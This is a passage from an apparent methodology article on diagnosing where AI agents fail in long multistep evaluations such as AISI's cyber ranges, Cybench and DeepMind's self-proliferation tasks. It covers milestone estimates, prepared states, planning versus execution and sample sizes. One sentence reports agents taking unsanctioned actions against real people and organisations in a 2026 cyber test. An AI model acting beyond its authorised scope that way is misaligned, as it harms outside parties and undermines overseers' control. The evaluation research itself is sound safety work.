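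Token limits affect long tasks most. Across 78 capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, though with a lot of variation. If this trend also holds within a task, the later steps of The Last Ones should each need more tokens, because they take an expert longer. A token limit would then create an apparent obstacle late in the chain, where few runs are available to check whether it is real.

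Sample sizes can also change with the token budget. For three of the models in its April chart, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI continued only 5 of 15 runs beyond 10 million tokens. The part of the chart least affected by the limit therefore uses the smallest samples.

To separate the two causes, an evaluator can record why each run ended and how many tokens it had used at each milestone. Suppose that four of the six runs in which agent E failed at the conversion program ran out of tokens during the repair. The evaluator can't tell whether those four would have succeeded with more tokens. If none would have, the conditional pass rate is 3 of 9, or 33%. If all four would have, it is 7 of 9, or 78%, and the program is hardly an obstacle. The evaluator can report only this range until the runs are repeated with a larger budget.

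McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, use a formula to judge whether a larger budget would still help. If y(T) is the average percentage of steps completed after T tokens, then

growth at the limit = (y(limit) − y(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate is the improvement from the last doubling of the budget, converted into percentage points per tenfold increase. A curve counts as a plateau if its growth rate is below 1. This is a strict test on The Last Ones, with five runs per model and a limit of 100 million tokens, because one extra step in one run raises the average by 0.6 percentage points, which gives a growth rate of about 2. A plateau therefore means that none of the five runs completed another step after 50 million tokens.

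Three of the five models were still improving at the limit, so their stopping points could change with a larger budget. The other two, Sonnet 4.5 and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, had reached a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 probably plateaued because it reached the limit of its ability early in the chain, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. AISI had found that the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget may help one version of a model but not another.

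A plateau is better evidence of a real obstacle than a low score at a small budget is, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability to continue. McFadyen and colleagues point out that turn limits, timeouts and poor management of the model's context can also cause a plateau. In their main experiments, for instance, the scaffold replaced earlier parts of a long run with the model's own summary. If the summary omits a detail that a later step requires, the agent may work for millions of tokens without progressing.

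Running out of tokens can be a result of bad planning, so whether an agent finishes within its budget can partly reflect its abilities. An agent that uses most of its tokens on dead ends has fewer left for the steps that matter, and a larger budget may let it succeed without planning any better. When extra tokens get an agent past the step where it had stopped, the evaluator learns that it could pass that step, but not whether it needed those tokens for difficult work or had wasted tokens on the way.

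### What a stopping point leaves unexplained

The token budget is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, stalled on The Last Ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11. It then stalled, while Opus 4.6 continued to an average of 16 steps under the same limit of 100 million tokens. Other models got past that point, so the range was not broken there either.

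That narrows the question considerably, but AISI still could not tell what had stopped GLM-5.2. The model may have lacked the cyber skill for a particular step, or it may have been unable to keep planning and executing over such a long task. The curve of steps against tokens would look the same in either case. The second possibility also combines planning with execution, and a better plan would help only if the problem was planning.

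The cause may also lie before the step where a run stops. Suppose an agent repairs the library's conversion program in a way that drops the heading from the top of the table. The table has the correct 2,316 rows, so the agent passes the second milestone. But the heading contained the name of the code list, and without that name the agent cannot find the account number for heating. The agent made a programming mistake at the second step, and the check there was too coarse to detect it. Because the agent's profile shows a failure at the third milestone, an evaluator might wrongly suspect that it is bad at looking things up.

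A stopping profile still helps evaluators decide where to look. A record of 100 million tokens is hard to read in full, but an evaluator can read what ten runs did just before and after the step where most of them stopped. Repeated failed attempts at the right action suggest a missing skill, as they did for Agent B. If the agent kept pursuing something irrelevant, poor planning is more likely, although the agent may also have avoided the step because it correctly judged that it couldn't do it. Reading the logs also reveals behaviour that step counts omit because it is off the expected path, such as the unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations that AISI discovered in a July 2026 cyber test.

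## Starting runs from a later milestone

Few runs reach the late steps of a hard task, so the evaluator can start some runs from a prepared state, an environment in which the earlier milestones are already complete. In the library task, the evaluator would put a working conversion program and the finished table in the folder and let the agent continue from there. Agent E produced the table in only three of its ten runs, but starting from the prepared state, it could try to find the account number in every run.

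Prepared states could also help with Cooling Tower, where runs that start at the control system would test the industrial steps directly.

Shao and colleagues deliberately avoid altering a task to bring agents to the step of interest. They report separately on the runs that get there unaided. This keeps every state realistic, but it can't produce data on a step that no run reaches.

### What a prepared state contains

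The state at a milestone includes both the files on the computer and what an agent would remember from doing the earlier steps itself. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. When an attempt passes a milestone, the system saves a snapshot of the workspace and the agent's record of completed work, useful findings and remaining goals. Attempts at the next milestone start from this saved state.

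*HospitalBench* (2026) tests agents on long chains of hospital chores. If an agent fails a subtask during calibration, the evaluators run that subtask alone, starting from a saved state that a scripted robot produced. They also give the agent one sentence stating the facts it would have carried over from earlier subtasks.

A prepared state can reveal information. An agent that finds a finished table in the library folder can infer that somebody thought the backup was worth converting. If each start has a fresh token budget, the agent may also get more tokens in total than it would in one continuous run. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators declare the state, the visible history, the revealed information and the budget at each starting point, because changing any of them changes what the pass rate means.

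### The milestone method

Google DeepMind researchers introduced the milestone method in 2024 to estimate success rates that are too low to observe directly. If an agent completes a task once in 400 attempts, an evaluator needs 400 runs on average to see a single success. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe the method and test it. The evaluator divides the task into n milestones and assumes that the agent can succeed only by completing all of them in a fixed order. The agent then makes a number of attempts at each milestone, starting as if it had completed the previous ones. The estimated success rate is the product of the pass rates:

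P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

The factors are conditional pass rates, like those in a stopping profile, but the evaluator can run as many attempts as they want at every milestone. When the agent never passed a milestone, even from a prepared state, the DeepMind researchers had an expert choose among the model's sampled actions.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each in 1 of 20 attempts, so its success rate is 1 in 400. In 100 complete runs, about 95 stop at the first milestone and about five reach the second. There is a 78% chance that none of the 100 succeeds. The evaluator could instead make 100 attempts at the first milestone and 100 at the second, which costs about the same if each milestone is half the task. Multiplying the two pass rates then gives an estimate of the success rate with about 9.5 times lower variance than the estimate from complete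 runs.

The advantage comes from adding difficulties instead of multiplying them. Let p be the true success rate, p₁ to pₙ the pass rates at the milestones, and N the number of runs at each starting point. The variance of each estimate, divided by p², is

complete runs: (1/p − 1) / N

milestones: approximately [(1/p₁ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)] / N

In the example, these are 3.99 and 0.38. The approximation slightly overstates the advantage. Højmark and colleagues prove that, if the milestones are necessary, dividing the task never increases the variance for a given N.

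Statisticians call the underlying idea multilevel splitting, and work on it goes back to a 1951 study of particle transmission. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version in which the rare event is a score above a high threshold, and the intermediate levels are lower thresholds. Any score above the highest threshold is also above the lower ones, so every level is necessary by definition. An agent, however, might finish a task without reaching a milestone that the evaluator chose poorly.

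### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks, each with two to eight milestones, in which each step uses the result of the one before. The tasks involved working in a terminal, running Python code and solving logic and maths problems. The agents used GPT-4o or, on some easier tasks, GPT-3.5. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, and submitted an answer whenever they reached a milestone. Each attempt at a later milestone continued from a randomly selected run in which the same agent had passed the previous milestone.

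The team compared the estimates with the success rates in the complete runs, which it graded in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer to every milestone in the set order. The estimates fitted these success rates well, with only one of the ten outside the 97.5% confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten fell outside. The table shows half of the tasks.

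| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of interval | Success rate, set order enforced | Success rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Fibonacci square | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |

Two of the seven misses, including the one on the Collatz sequence, were by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs. But the estimate was below the final-answer success rate on all ten tasks, and on the scavenger hunt it was half that rate.

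The estimates are too low because the product covers only one way of succeeding:

P(success) = P(success through every milestone in order) + P(success in any other way)

An agent may take the steps in another order, like the library agent that reads the note about duplicates before it adds up the entries. It may also skip a step. One milestone in the ten tasks had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing the right one. An agent may also find a route that nobody planned for. The expected solution to one problem used kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour, so it never produced the intermediate result. An agent can also complete a milestone but fail to submit it.

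Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method, so the bias is probably worse in realistic tasks. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can often fix the bugs in any order. The method is better suited to setting up a cryptocurrency wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, and can hardly change the order.

An estimate that is too low is a serious problem when the question is whether a dangerous agent can succeed at all. It matters less for diagnosis, because the evaluator can look at the separate pass rates and ignore their product. A 5% pass rate at a milestone is still evidence that the agent has trouble there. That rate is misleading if the agent can finish the task without passing the milestone, since helping the agent pass it might then make little difference.

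### Human-written states and the agent's own

Even with the order enforced, the estimate failed for one task, in which the agent modifies a program, runs it, and modifies it again according to the output. The agent succeeded in 1 of 100 complete runs, but the milestone estimate was 0.1%. Only seven of the 100 attempts had passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, so every attempt at the second milestone started from one of these.

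The team then reran the second milestone, starting from a human-written solution, and the estimate rose to 4.3%. The agent passed the first milestone about 7% of the time, so it must have passed the second in more than half of the attempts that started from the human-written solution, and hardly ever when it started from its own work.

One success in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate between 0.03% and 5.4%, so the test can't show which estimate is better. But it shows that the choice of starting state can change an estimate by a factor of about 40. Human-written states can raise the pass rate if they are cleaner than anything the agent would produce, or lower it if they are so unlike the agent's own work that they confuse it. States from the agent's own runs are more realistic, but there may be very few of them. Here, 100 attempts started from at most seven different states.

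Tests of coding agents show the same effect on a larger scale. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) had seven models fix series of related bugs in real programs. The models solved 58.9% of bugs on average when the program already contained correct fixes for the earlier bugs in a series, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. The two conditions should give similar results on the first bug in each series, which has no earlier fixes, and GPT-5.5 solved 61% and 63% of those bugs. On the third bug, it solved 76% with correct earlier fixes and 28% with its own.

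*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) found a similar drop on larger pieces of software development. Models scored above 80% when each piece started from a correct version of the program, but no model scored more than 38% when it continued from its own work. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

An evaluator can use such comparisons to find mistakes that a stopping profile puts in the wrong place. In the simplest of Jin and colleagues' three set-ups, 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same model had solved when it started from the correct state. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because an agent doesn't solve the same bug every time. But the most common cause that Jin and colleagues could trace was an earlier fix that left something out. In the library task, an agent whose repair drops the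 heading from the table won't find the account number. If it finds the number when given the evaluator's table, the evaluator knows to look for a mistake before the third milestone.

Better results from a prepared state don't prove that the agent's earlier work was faulty, though, because a fresh start can also remove other difficulties. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), Horstmann, Lin and colleagues gave agents a seven-stage analysis of fly behaviour. The agents did several stages well in isolation but less well as part of the whole analysis, including three stages whose tests did not depend on the earlier results. The team suggests that the agents had trouble managing long instructions and staying focused on the task.

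Peng and colleagues propose comparing the product of the pass rates with the success rate in complete runs. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the predicted rate of completing all four is 41%. An actual rate of 10% would mean that something about the full run makes the work harder, while a rate above 41% could mean that the agent recovers from errors or finds other routes. Leaving out routes makes the prediction too low, and starting runs from unrealistically clean states makes it too high. These errors can cancel out, so a prediction that matches the actual success rate doesn't show that the method's assumptions hold.

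### When every attempt fails

In 2024, DeepMind researchers gave agents ten attempts at each milestone of several tasks related to self-proliferation, an agent's ability to set itself up and acquire resources without help. On a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 of their attempts. The researchers calculated that the upper limit on the probability of completing the whole task in one trial was less than 1 in 2,700.

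An agent in use may try far more than once. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that what such a record supports then depends on what a failed attempt costs. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all the milestones in an unbroken sequence. If it keeps its progress, it only has to pass each milestone once, with as many failures in between as its budget allows. For k milestones that the agent passes with a small probability p, its chance of finishing within a large number of attempts B is approximately

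progress lost: B × pᵏ

progress kept: (B × p)ᵏ / k!

These figures hold while the chance of finishing is still small. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the first figure but multiplies the second by 16.

Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones, and an evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within a set number of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If each failure erases all progress, these results support a limit of at least 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10.

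The two limits are easy to check approximately. If the agent passed every milestone 8.8% of the time, it would fail 40 times in a row with a probability of 2.5%, so the record cannot rule out that pass rate. The chance of four passes in a row would then be about 0.006%. Such a sequence could start at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total chance is just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four passes, consecutive or not, and has a 0.8% chance of getting them in ten attempts and a 1.2% chance in eleven.

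Real tasks often fall between these extremes. An intruder may have to start again if a defender locks them out, but can try another command if one fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cover tasks where the agent keeps its progress only at certain milestones.

All these limits assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route. They also assume that its chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the run. The 40 attempts don't test either assumption. The coding results make the second look plausible, since those agents did better from clean states than from states they had reached themselves.

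Multiplying the pass rates for separate milestones can underestimate an agent's success rate on the whole task when passing one milestone makes passing the next more likely. Suppose an agent picks a workable approach in 1 of 20 runs, and this choice decides whether it passes each of the task's two milestones. If it starts from a scripted state at each milestone, it has to choose an approach again each time, so it passes each milestone in 1 of 20 attempts, and the product is 1 in 400. In a complete run, an agent that passes the first milestone has already picked a workable approach, so it also passes the second, and its true success rate is 1 in 20. Using starting states from the agent's own successful runs would avoid this error if those states preserved the choice.

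Small samples also make diagnosis less reliable. An agent that fails a milestone in all ten runs could still have a true pass rate as high as 31%, so the failures don't show that it lacks the skill to pass.

### Planning and execution disappear together

To help explain why GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones, an evaluator could start the model from a prepared state just before the step where it usually stalls, with a fresh context and a full budget. If the model then passed the step, it evidently had the skill, and the length of the original run would be a more likely cause of the stall. If it failed again, it might lack the skill, or it might still fail to identify the next step.

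The same uncertainty remains for agents A and B, which both usually stop before producing the readable table. If they start with the table already in the folder, both may finish the task, which would confirm that the conversion is their main obstacle. But starting there skips both the planning and the execution of every earlier step, so neither agent has to notice the conversion program or repair it. The evaluator can't tell that A lacked information or direction while B lacked a programming skill.

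An earlier start doesn't distinguish the two agents either. If both begin with the right backup file, A may still overlook the conversion program and B will still fail to repair it, so both will have a low pass rate at the second milestone. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to leave the program broken and tell the agents to repair it.

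## What a gap between guided and unguided runs can show

An evaluator who tells agents A and B to repair the conversion program gives both of them part of a plan. In a simple model, the size of the resulting gap between guided and unguided runs depends on planning and execution.

### Success as a product

Suppose that an agent finds a workable plan with probability q and, once it has one, executes it correctly with probability s. A perfect plan from the evaluator replaces q with 1, so

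unguided success rate = q × s

guided success rate = s

guidance gap = s × (1 − q)

The model multiplies the two probabilities because neither ability can make up for a lack of the other. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to agents that look for rewards in a simulated 3D arena. It multiplies navigation by vision because being able to navigate is no use to an agent that can't see.

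The table applies the model to three invented agents.

| Agent | q | s | Unguided | Guided | Gap | Guided ÷ unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15% | 50% | 35 points | 3.3 |
| H | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 10% | 1 point | 1.1 |
| J | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2% | 2% | 1.8 points | 10 |

Agent G often fails because it lacks a workable plan, so giving it one helps a lot and its gap is large. Agent H nearly always finds a workable plan itself and fails when carrying it out, so its gap is small. Agent J's gap is misleading because it is almost as small as H's, even though J finds a workable plan only one time in ten, much less often than G.

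The gap is small for J because of a floor effect: it can't be larger than the guided success rate, which is only 2%. If an evaluator runs J on each of 40 tasks once with a plan and once without, there is a 41% chance that all 80 runs fail. The evaluator would then report a gap of zero, even though a plan makes J ten times as likely to succeed.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that supplied written plans for simulated customer-service tasks. One of the five models, from MiniMax, failed all 27 runs with a plan and all 27 matched runs without one. Even if we treat the runs as independent, its success rate with a plan could be as high as 13%. Failing equally with and without a plan doesn't show that the model plans well.

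A ceiling effect can also limit the gap. An agent that succeeds in 95% of unguided runs can gain at most five percentage points, however much easier the plan makes the task.

Dividing the guided rate by the unguided rate avoids the floor effect in principle, because the ratio is 1/q and doesn't depend on s, but the ratio is unstable when successes are rare. If J succeeds in 10 of 500 guided runs and 1 of 500 unguided runs, the ratio is 10. One more unguided success would halve it, and with no unguided successes it would be undefined. Evaluators should report both success rates and the number of runs, so that readers can calculate the difference and the ratio and see how uncertain they are.

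### Comparing the two deficits

A large ratio shows that an agent plans badly, but planning may still not be its binding limit. Removing the planning deficit raises the success rate to s, and removing the execution deficit raises it to q. Planning is therefore the binding limit only if q is smaller than s. Since q equals the unguided rate divided by the guided rate, this condition is the same as

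unguided success rate < (guided success rate)²

Agent G meets the condition, because 15% is less than 50% squared, which is 25%. Agent J does not meet it, because a perfect plan would raise its success rate to 2%, while perfect execution would raise it to 10%. Execution is therefore its main limit, even though its planning is also poor.

The rule also fits the earlier example. If the five questions had supplied only a plan, Agent A's binding limit would be planning, because its unguided rate of 10% is below the square of its 70% guided rate, which is 49%. Agent B's binding limit would be execution, because its unguided rate of 10% is above the square of its 15% guided rate, which is about 2%.

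To measure both deficits directly, an evaluator needs four kinds of run. The agent uses either its own plan or the evaluator's, and either executes the steps itself or has someone else do so. In the library task, for example, a programmer could repair whatever the agent asks them to repair, without suggesting what to do next. The model predicts these success rates for agent J:

| | Agent executes | Evaluator supplies execution |
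|---|---|---|
| Agent plans | 0.2% | 10% |
| Evaluator supplies the plan | 2% | 100% |

Both deficits hold J back at once. The plan multiplies its success rate by 10, perfect execution by 50, and the two together by 500. In percentage points, the plan alone adds 1.8 and execution alone adds 9.8, but together they add 99.8. The other 88 points appear only when J gets both kinds of help, so no definite share of its failures can be attributed to planning.

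The runs with both kinds of help also test the experiment itself. If they often fail, the plan is wrong, the task is broken or the model is missing something. *LERa* (2025) used complete plans and near-perfect execution to study how simulated household robots recover from errors. With no unexpected changes in the scene, these agents always succeeded in two of the simulators but only about 75% of the time in a third, ALFRED. Some failures came from bugs in the simulator. Others came from ambiguous plans. For example, an agent needed a knife that was in one of several drawers and went to an empty one.

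Swapping models is often easier than supplying perfect plans and execution. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) split an agent into a planner and an executor and varied the model in each role separately on 84 banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The success rate was around 50% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor. It was about 30% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, whether the executor was the same model or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The planner apparently mattered more. But it could also look up information about the environment and write detailed instructions, so a better planner may have done some of the executor's work.

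### What guidance changes besides the plan

In the model, the evaluator's help only supplies a plan. Real hints rarely do only that. The table lists five other effects, each with an example from the library task and a control.

| Other effect | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals facts | The second question discloses that the conversion program is broken | Give the order of the steps without the facts, and compare with the facts alone |
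| Narrows the search | The first question sends the agent to the backups among several hundred files | Give other runs an irrelevant or wrong hint of the same length |
| Confirms progress | A question about a table's rows confirms that making a table was right | Give a hint at one milestone only |
| Allows more work | Each question comes with its own token budget | Give guided and unguided runs the same total tokens and attempts |
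| Imposes a route | The fourth question asks for the total before the agent removes duplicates | Try several valid plans, and count the tasks that the agent solves only without help |

The facts in a hint can produce a large gap on their own. In *Memphis* (2026), a simulated task where an agent buys parts and has lamps made, a hint tells the agent where to buy the parts, who can wire them and what to use as stands. The hint raised one agent's average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps. The agent may also have planned badly, but we can't tell from this comparison, because the hint contained what an earlier agent had needed to find out for itself.

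*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) comes closer to testing hints about the order of steps without revealing facts about the task. Six agents continued household tasks from the same 116 states, with the same history and remaining budget. A general reminder to consider dependencies between the requirements changed success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 points. Some runs also included an example explaining that a mug has to be heated before it goes on the table. With the example, one agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to 58.3%, and three others gained between 5 and 12 points over their original rates. The strongest agent fell from 89.7% to 85.3%. Because the example did not reveal where anything was, the gains are better evidence of a planning deficit than the gain in *Memphis* is.

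A plan can also contain an insight that is harder to find than the order of the steps. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested agents on experiments in which the simulator had incorrect physics. Advice to be less certain did not help. Telling agents a stronger model's strategy solved one type of problem for two models and reduced errors on another type, but did nothing for two more. Because the evaluators had written that hint after looking at results on the test tasks, they preregistered a second test on newly generated tasks. This is a sensible precaution for any hint whose writer has seen the solutions.

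Extra text might affect an agent regardless of its content. To check this, Zhang, Xu and Chen gave some runs a plan and others the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policy. Across 265 pairs of runs with four models, the success rate was 7.2 points higher with the plan than with the shuffled words (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). Shuffled words added only 1.9 points compared with no text (−3.4 to 7.1), so the plan's content probably mattered. But shuffled words are unreadable, so they don't control for coherent but useless advice. There is also no record of what information the plans' author had.

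In the same experiment, the models were also asked to write their own plans first, a control that evaluators could easily add to other tests. Compared with shuffled words, Qwen's own plan raised its success rate by 17 points and the evaluators' plan raised it by 13, a difference well within chance. If an agent does as well with its own written plan as with the evaluators', it can plan but doesn't always do so unless told to. A small change to the scaffold may then be enough to remove the deficit. The other three models did somewhat worse with their own plans than with the evaluators', though these differences could also be due to chance.

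Giving an agent wrong hints shows how readily it follows hints regardless of whether they are right. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), four models adopted a wrong answer in 24% of cases when the hint came from the user and in 15% when it appeared as the model's own earlier message. When the wording was identical, the effect of the supposed speaker was uncertain. A control hint should therefore match the real one in wording, position and length.

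Unequal budgets are easier to fix, but evaluators don't always fix them. *Cybench* set different iteration limits for guided and unguided runs. Extra steps or attempts can raise the success rate even if the hints are useless. Equal limits may not be enough, because an agent can stop early. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, traced two apparent differences between agents to one agent that had used little of its budget.

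An imposed route can also lower an agent's success rate and hide a planning deficit. *Grounded World Model* (2026) split a robot's instructions into smaller steps, which raised one system's success rate from 73% to 87% and lowered another's from 47% to 30%. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), hints for a database task led a Qwen model to stop checking its assumptions against the stored values, and its success rate fell. A small or negative gap may therefore mean that the plan suited the agent badly, so an evaluator should check which tasks the agent solved only without help.

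### When planning and execution interact

Even with perfect controls, the formula q × s describes an agent that plans only once, before execution. Agents usually change their plans as they work. Suppose agent G can tell when an attempt has failed and can make up to three attempts. Without help, it chooses a new plan each time and succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. With a perfect plan, its success rate is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. Compared with single attempts, the gap grows from 35 to 49 points, but the ratio falls from 3.3 to 2.3. An evaluator who calculated q from that ratio would get 0.44 instead of 0.3.

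Execution can also improve planning. An agent that inspects files well learns things that help it choose the next step, so it may plan better if someone else does the inspecting. And an agent can choose a plan that suits its skills. Agent B cannot repair the conversion program but might be able to write a new one. If so, the evaluator's plan would steer it towards the step it does worst.

A plan that is correct at the start may later become wrong. The agents in *LERa* had complete plans, but some could not replan. When a change in an object's state made a planned action impossible, they went on to the next action and eventually failed. Under the model, these would count as execution failures because the agents had a plan. But planning includes replanning, so they are planning failures that the supplied plan did not prevent.

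Agents may also stray from a good plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) replaced a general scaffold, which writes a plan and then acts step by step, with software designed for the type of plan the agent had chosen. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. A low guided success rate may therefore be due to the scaffold rather than missing skills.

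Averaging over tasks can also distort the estimate of q. Suppose q and s are both 0.9 on half the tasks and both 0.1 on the other half. The unguided success rate is 41% and the guided rate is 50%, so the estimate of q is 0.82, but its true average is 0.5. The estimate is too high because it gives the most weight to tasks the agent executes well, which are also the tasks it plans well. Evaluators can reduce this error by calculating the rates separately for easy and hard tasks.

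Researchers can also look for the cause of a failure without giving hints. Burden and colleagues compare an agent's results on many tasks that make different demands, and infer which combination of abilities best explains them. An agent that fails to find a hidden reward might lack navigation skill, memory or the understanding that hidden objects still exist. If it does well on other tasks that need navigation and memory, the third explanation becomes more likely. Likewise, if an agent fails a long task but passes others whose steps are equally difficult but come in an obvious order, it probably has trouble planning. This method avoids the side effects of hints, but it needs a varied set of tasks and an accurate description of what each one demands.

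### How many runs are enough

Chance can also produce or hide a gap, so an evaluator has to decide how many runs to make. The best design uses the same tasks in both conditions and compares the results task by task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for comparisons between models, because some tasks are easier than others for both models and comparing task by task removes that shared variation.

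With one guided and one unguided run per task, a pair in which both runs succeed or both fail carries no information about which condition is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out. What matters is the share of pairs with different outcomes, D. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)]² / d²

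pairs. Medical researchers use the same formula, for instance in *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, where two methods examine the same teeth.

| Share of pairs with different outcomes | Pairs needed for a 5-point gap | Pairs needed for a 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | Impossible, because the gap can't exceed this share |
| 25% | 780 | 47 |
| 50% | 1,570 | 96 |

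The middle row is a reasonable guide for agents that succeed about half the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of their differences is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, which gives 25% at p = 0.5. Guided and unguided runs of one model may not follow this pattern, so a small pilot is a good idea.

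AISI puts the cost of an Opus 4.6 run at roughly $85, so 47 pairs of runs would cost about $8,000 and 780 pairs about $133,000.

An evaluator can also work backward from the number of tasks to the smallest gap a test could detect. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), in an appendix on its paired comparisons, gives this gap as 2.80 × the standard deviation of the paired differences / √n. With D at 25%, a test of 40 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of at least about 22 points. The threshold rises if the evaluator tests many models and kinds of hint at once. For 78 comparisons, the strictest correction replaces 2.80 with 4.26, which more than doubles the number of pairs needed to detect the same gap.

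If guided and unguided outcomes are independent, the evaluator would need about 30 pairs of runs to detect the gap for the invented agent G, 530 for J and 13,500 for H. The plan helps H by only one point, which is too little to justify 13,500 pairs. It is more useful to show that H's gap is small, and 200 pairs would usually be enough to rule out a gap of more than about ten points.

Very small experiments need a different test, since these formulas rely on an approximation that fails when few pairs differ. If six pairs differ and the guided run does better in all six, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.03. With five out of five, the p-value is 0.06. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the less conservative mid-p version, which gives 0.03 for five out of five.

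### Repeated runs and new tasks

An evaluator with only 40 tasks can still run each one several times. How much this helps depends on how much an agent's results vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running coding agents ten times on the same 500 software repairs. For a given agent and settings, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

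Scores vary more when there are fewer tasks. If the tasks are otherwise similar, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 5.3 points on 40. Detecting a 5-point gap would then take about 18 runs per task in each condition, or 720 guided and 720 unguided runs. Detecting a 20-point gap would take only two runs per task in each condition. These totals are close to the middle row of the table, although they come from a different kind of measurement.

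Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which is supposed to make its output repeatable, did not remove the variation. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, and a small difference in wording could lead to a different search and outcome. A hint changes the text from the start, so evaluators can pair guided and unguided runs of the same task but can't treat them as the same run with and without help.

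Repeated runs also don't replace new tasks. The variance of an average gap is

(variance of the true gap between tasks + run-to-run variance / runs per task) / number of tasks

More runs per task reduce only the second term. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 7.3 points for the average success rate. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too low. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compared two conditions 13 times on each of 36 tasks. Its 468 pairs were statistically equivalent to only about 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and outcome.

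Whether this matters depends on the question. An evaluator who wants to know why an agent fails on The Last Ones can repeat runs on that range, since the conclusion concerns only that range. But to claim that an agent is generally bad at planning attacks, the evaluator needs many different ranges, and very few exist.

Running the same condition twice shows how much of a gap could be due to chance. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles with and without their authors' hints. Withholding the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0. Only about 40 puzzles had hints, so these drops amount to four and six puzzles. The other 215 had no hints, so their prompts were identical in both runs, yet between 9 and 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong and a similar number changed the other way. At that rate, chance would typically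 change the number of hinted puzzles solved by about two. The hints therefore probably helped both models, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

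## Subtask questions as guidance: the Cybench experiments

Cybench, which a Stanford team released in 2024, was an early comparison of guided and unguided runs. Eight models attempted 40 capture-the-flag tasks, once without help and once with a series of guiding questions. They succeeded in 31 of 320 attempts without the questions and 35 of 320 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also published results for every model on every task, which show where the questions helped and where they hindered.

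### Tasks, questions and measures

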